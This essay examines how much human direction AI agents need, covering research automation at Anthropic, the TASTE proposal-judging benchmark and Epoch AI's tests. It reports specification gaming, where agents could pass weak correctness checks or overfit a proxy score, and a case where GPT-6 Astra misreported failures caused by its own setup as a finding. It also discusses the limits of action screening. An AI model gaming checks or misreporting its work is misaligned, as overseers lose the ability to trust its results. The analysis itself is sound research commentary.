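Someone still has to write the correctness checks, which contain most of the specification in this kind of task. If the checks confirmed only that the code finishes and produces a model, an agent could make training faster by skipping half the data. A weak agent might never find that shortcut, but a strong one that tries hundreds of changes probably would. People may therefore need to write more thorough checks as agents improve, although they can reuse them for every later run.

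Anthropic also warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training. If Anthropic wanted cheaper training of its large models, a high score on this test would be only a step toward that goal.

### Agents on a research problem with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of leaving a group of Claude agents to solve an open problem in AI safety. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and researchers can study a version of that situation now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

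The score compares a strong model trained by a weak supervisor with two reference points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when researchers train it on correct answers. The result is the share of the distance between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (method's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

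Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. On the scale in the example, those results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Humans set the direction by choosing the problem and creating the scoring rubric, which Anthropic describes as their only meaningful role.

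The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they worked more hours. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, they put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and they recovered more of the gap per hour than the agents did. Nobody knows how much they would have recovered in 800 hours. But this doesn't weaken the evidence about how much direction agents need, since the agents' extra hours cost money and didn't take up anyone's time.

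A bigger problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models Anthropic uses in its products. A likely explanation is that the agents had 800 hours to try methods against the same score. The more methods they tried, the greater the chance that the best-scoring one did well partly because of a quirk of the models and data in the experiment. How well a method works can also depend on the gap in ability between the two models, which may be different for larger models.

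The agents did what the rubric rewarded, but the score was only a proxy for what people wanted, which was a way to supervise powerful models. Somebody had to notice the difference, and it showed only when people tried the method elsewhere. People could write a stricter rubric that tests each method on models of several sizes, though this would take more computing. They would then have to decide which sizes to test and how much a failure on one of them should count.

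A theorem is different because people want the statement itself. Nobody needs to test the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on larger cases. The mathematical results are the strongest evidence that big, original work can need very little direction, but for the same reason they are the least like other work. The clinic's owner, for example, could give an agent a score for her booking system, such as the share of slots that patients fill, but the agent might reach 100% by overbooking every physiotherapist.

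### Who had already done the explaining

People had already specified the 3-SAT problem by October 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated the hypothesis 27 years earlier, and by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers have relied on it or on a stronger version. Training on that literature teaches a model what a refutation would have to prove and why it would matter, so in Liang's terms, the agent's prior covered almost all of the intent.

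The earlier work of stating the problem counts as human effort, but people don't have to repeat it for each new attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic both used the same question, and neither had to formulate it. A well-posed question can serve every agent that works on it until one of them finds the answer, and then someone has to come up with a new question. Specifying a clinic's cancellation rule, by contrast, helps only that clinic.

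The successes also don't show that most frontier problems need so little direction. A prompt was usually enough for the 372 results, but on more than 3,600 other problems, the model made no progress that OpenAI published. Some of those may be beyond any current model, while others might have needed only a suggestion from someone who knew the field. A company could find out by randomly choosing half of the unsolved problems, having a mathematician spend an hour advising the agent on each, and giving the agent the same amount of computing on both halves. If the agent solved many more of the advised problems, that would show that direction still helps a good deal on hard problems, even when the question is perfectly clear.

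This kind of advice can take very different amounts of work. A mathematician who picks which case of a conjecture the agents should attempt does so once, however long the proof is. One who suggests the method supplies an idea the agents may not have had. One who reads every draft and tells the agents which approaches are hopeless has to stay involved until the work ends.

Much research also lacks an easy test of success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved mathematics accepts only problems whose proposed solutions a program can verify, and those are a minority even within mathematics. A historian's explanation of a war or a designer's new chair has no such test.

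People also have to choose which problems to attempt. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics issued a statement condemning OpenAI, in which it wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. In one sense mathematicians had asked, since they had published the problems as open. But OpenAI decided which 4,000 to attempt and when to release the answers. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could use them in many ways, some of them practical. There is no ready-made list of those uses, so deciding which to try would be new work.

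Where no such list exists, people still have to tell the agent what is worth finding. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Claude could have met a request for weaknesses by finding minor flaws, so one of the prompts, which Willison quotes, reads "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody had already told Claude this.

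## Whether agents can choose what to work on

The clinic's owner decided herself that she needed an online booking system. If she had asked an agent what would help the clinic most, the right answer might have been to hire another physiotherapist, or to change nothing. Choosing what to work on is the most basic kind of planning, because all her later instructions depend on it.

Most of the evidence on whether agents can choose what to work on comes from AI research, where companies have detailed records and a strong reason to study these choices. Researchers have tested agents on choices ranging from the next step in someone else's investigation to the plan for a new project.

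### Choosing the next step

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic went through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work from before that choice and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

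Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic points out that the comparison favors the model, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose a researcher and a model have equally good judgment, and each picks a sensible next step 80% of the time. If we compare them only at moments when the researcher went wrong, the model will still choose sensibly at about 80% of those moments and win those comparisons. Researchers probably go wrong more often at harder moments, where a model is also more likely to go wrong, so an equally good model might win less often than that, but it should still win more than half the time.

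Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This selection is unfair in the opposite direction, so the two results are more useful together. If a share d of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model's overall win rate is

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If researchers are on a detour at a fifth of the moments, the model wins 29% of the time. It would win 50% of the time only if they were on a detour at about two-thirds of the moments. The estimate is rough, since it leaves out middling moves and the 20% figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview. Still, it suggests that in spring 2026 the researchers usually had the better idea.

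An agent can't tell beforehand which steps will turn out to be detours. If it suggested an alternative at each of 100 steps, 20 of which were detours, about 13 of its suggestions would improve on a detour and 16 would improve on a strong move. The researcher would have to distinguish those 29 suggestions from the 71 that didn't help.

The judge also has hindsight only about the researcher's choice and has to predict what would have followed the model's. This favours the model at a detour, because nobody has seen its idea fail, and favours the researcher at a strong moment.

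Every model faced the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more wins, is more informative than either figure alone. Treating the two results as separate samples gives the 13-point rise a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the models probably improved, but perhaps only slightly.

The way Anthropic found the moments may also explain part of the rise. The researchers were already working with Claude when they took these detours, so the 129 moments exclude any detour that the Claude model of the time helped them avoid. That puts models from the same period at a disadvantage compared with later ones. A Claude judge might also rate a newer model's suggestions higher because of their phrasing.

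In all these sessions, the researcher had already decided what to investigate. Finding out why a training run crashes takes judgment, but it doesn't involve deciding whether the run was worth doing.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to that decision by asking models which of two proposed AI safety projects was better. The study started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backward from each one to a question that might have prompted it, such as why defences that score well in tests fail against real attacks. It then generated three new proposals for each of 45 such questions, some of which people wrote, for a total of 135.

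Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people rated the answers to each question, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't joined the same discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time, when tossing coins would have given 50%. Recordings of the discussions show why they disagreed.

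| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% |
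| Other | 19% |

Closer reading and better background knowledge could resolve many of these disagreements, but not the two largest groups, which make up 44% of the total. Two researchers can fully understand a proposal and still disagree about whether it will work or matter.

Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterward was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence. In the rest, one experienced researcher's preference did not help predict another's.

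Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from clearer cases. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The confident researcher's preference counts as the correct answer, and they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

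The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 70%. The researchers' 77% is almost as uncertain. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers, but the gap could be anywhere from five to 30 points.

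Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If 19 models all guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best score would be about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both setups.

The other models' scores show no sign that judgment is improving with each release. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they do very well on general tests of agents.

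The models may struggle partly because training teaches them to value answers that do what the prompt asks. They kept doing so here, even though they were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals responded to the same question, the question seemed to determine the models' choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals responded to different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

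Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of projects that responded to different questions. These pairs come closest to testing the choice of a problem, since the two projects usually tackle different ones. Researchers agreed about 79% of the time on a set of such pairs nearly twice as large. The samples are too small to show whether the ten-point gap is real, so Fable 5 may be closer to the researchers at choosing between problems than its overall score suggests.

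Examples of researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake if it read two years of emails and learned which suppliers the owner prefers but not why.

### What counts as a correct choice

A model can lose marks on TASTE by disagreeing with a researcher who is wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher recognises it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

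agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Under this formula, researchers who agree 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time, so a model that was always right would score only 87%. Agreement barely above chance can also hide some real judgment, because the initial 53% is the agreement expected if each researcher were right 62% of the time.

The formula assumes that researchers' mistakes are independent. If they all favor a fashionable technique, they can be wrong in the same way, and a model that avoids the technique will look worse than one that copies them.

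Whether this matters depends on what people want from the agent. If a laboratory wants an agent to choose projects as its staff would, it should measure the agent's agreement with them. The agent then has to learn the different weights that staff give to novelty and importance, just as it would have to learn the clinic owner's view of who should get a free slot. A laboratory that wants the most useful projects should measure results instead. Trying a technique could settle many of the disagreements about whether it will work.

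The proposals that Baig and colleagues started from were each designed for one or two researchers working for four months with up to $15,000 of computing a month. On those terms, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take 200 to 400 person-months and up to $3 million of computing. Agents could do much of that work, which might make it affordable to try every proposal, but somebody would still have to decide which of the 50 results was most valuable.

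TASTE also covers only one part of choosing what to work on, because Claude wrote all the proposals and the researchers and models only compared them. A model could be good at picking the better of two ideas but unable to come up with good ideas itself, or the reverse.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude itself rates the work, using Epoch AI's scale for how far AI automates a task. A Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.

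On Epoch AI's definition, an AI that leads still works under supervision and from a person's request, and that person has usually chosen the problem. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, but the scale doesn't require this.

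An agent could lead a large share of the work without choosing any of it. Suppose a team spends a month on one decision about what to study and 99 tasks that follow from it. If Claude leads 26 of those tasks, it leads 26% of the work, counting the decision and each task equally. If the team later lets Claude make the decision too, the index rises by only one point, to 27%, even though the team no longer sets its own direction.

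The share of tasks Claude leads can also grow without Claude taking over people's work. Suppose people do 99 tasks and Claude leads one. If Claude then leads 34 more that nobody would have done before, such as clearing up old errors, its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 out of 134), while people still do the same 99. Anthropic's engineers do use Claude for such work, though nothing suggests that it accounts for the whole increase.

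A sharp rise may also reflect where the line falls between two levels. According to Soni, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work in August. That share must include some of the work Claude led, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. If it includes all the work Claude led, about two-thirds of the research work was one level below "leads". A modest improvement in the agent, or a modest increase in people's trust, could then move much of that work up to "leads".

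None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but supervision has become less direct. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, which took more than a billion decisions that month, and it blocked about one in 47,000. People couldn't have made that many decisions, so they can't supervise an agent that leads a task by approving each action. We also can't learn much from the roughly 21,000 blocked actions about whether agents are working on the right problems, since an agent can work on a worthless problem without doing anything a screen would block.

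According to Anthropic, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, but 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. Agents may have chosen their own projects and had different priorities from the staff, or people may have assigned them more safety projects. Recording who proposed each project would show which explanation is right.

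Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for an investigation, and METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled how much of the work Claude had taken over. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like its 26% figure.

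### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested agents on work its employees do regularly, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Epoch's staff judged the agents' work by the standards they apply to one another. A score of 100% means they would be content to automate the task, and a lower score means a person would have to revise or reject the result.

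In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best two of six models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes the next round, published on November 17, which again tested six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

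An average of 82% can leave a lot of work for people. If an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it does so about 1% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

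The clearest failure of judgment happened in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was testing other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them. The agent shouldn't have needed to be told to fix the setup, because anyone asking for the experiment would want that and wouldn't think to say so.

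In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Choosing what to leave out is a planning decision, and Fable 5.1 evidently didn't learn how to make it from the examples. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at picking up patterns from examples.

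Hong found related weaknesses in the November models, which reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference can't replace the person who decides whether a result is good enough. Letting it revise its work may not help, because it overrates its first version.

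This preference is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's figures, because Claude did the judging for both the next-step test and the 26% figure. In the check on strong moments, the judge in the next-step test sided with the researcher about four times in five, so it didn't simply favour models.

Anthropic's models improved by 17 points between the two rounds and OpenAI's didn't improve, yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The rounds were only three weeks apart, and a handful of tasks can make an average jump, so the 17-point gain isn't a reliable measure of the rate of progress. The gap between the two models in the same round is better evidence, since both did the same work, and it suggests that skill on standard tests doesn't guarantee skill at work that people have defined less fully.

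Agents do meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, but an employee still decides whether a chart is needed and what it should show.

### Which choices agents are getting better at

| Evidence | What a person had already settled | What was left to the agent | Are newer models better? |
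|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step test | The problem and the goal | What to try next | Probably |
| TASTE | Which proposals to compare | Which one is better | No clear sign |
| Anthropic's 26% | Usually the request | Most of the work | People let Claude lead far more, which isn't the same thing |
| Epoch AI's tasks | The assignment and the standard | The approach, and what matters in the results | Yes for Anthropic's, not for OpenAI's |

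The gap is closing for choices within a project that somebody has already chosen, but the evidence on choices between projects is limited and shows no steady improvement. The strongest result on choices between projects is Fable 5's 69% on proposals that tackle different questions, which comes from only one model and 74 pairs.

Part of the difference may be due to how soon the results of a choice are known. A researcher who follows a wrong lead in a crash investigation usually finds out within the session, and developers can train a model on many such episodes. A bad choice of project may not become apparent for four months, and experts may still disagree about it afterward. If this explanation is right, agents should improve next at choosing projects whose value becomes clear within days, such as small experiments on cheap models.

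Anthropic argues that poor judgment about what to work on may not hold agents back much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while new ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come years apart. When experiments take few resources, running more of them can also replace some judgment. Someone who picks the better of two projects 60% of the time can be sure of including it by running both, which takes twice the resources. Running ten projects takes ten times as much as running one, and Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue.

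Running more projects also produces more results that someone has to interpret. An agent that can't tell a discovery from a fault in its own setup, as GPT-6 Astra couldn't, would produce more false findings if it ran ten experiments instead of one. The effort people saved by not choosing projects would then go into deciding which results to believe.

None of these tests let an agent choose freely. A laboratory could test this by giving an agent and an experienced researcher the same budget and general purpose, and letting each pick ten small projects. Other agents would carry out all 20, so that differences in execution didn't affect the comparison, and reviewers would rate the results without knowing who had picked each project. The researcher and the agent would also have to write down beforehand what they expected each project to show, so that reviewers could tell good judgment from a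 lucky result.
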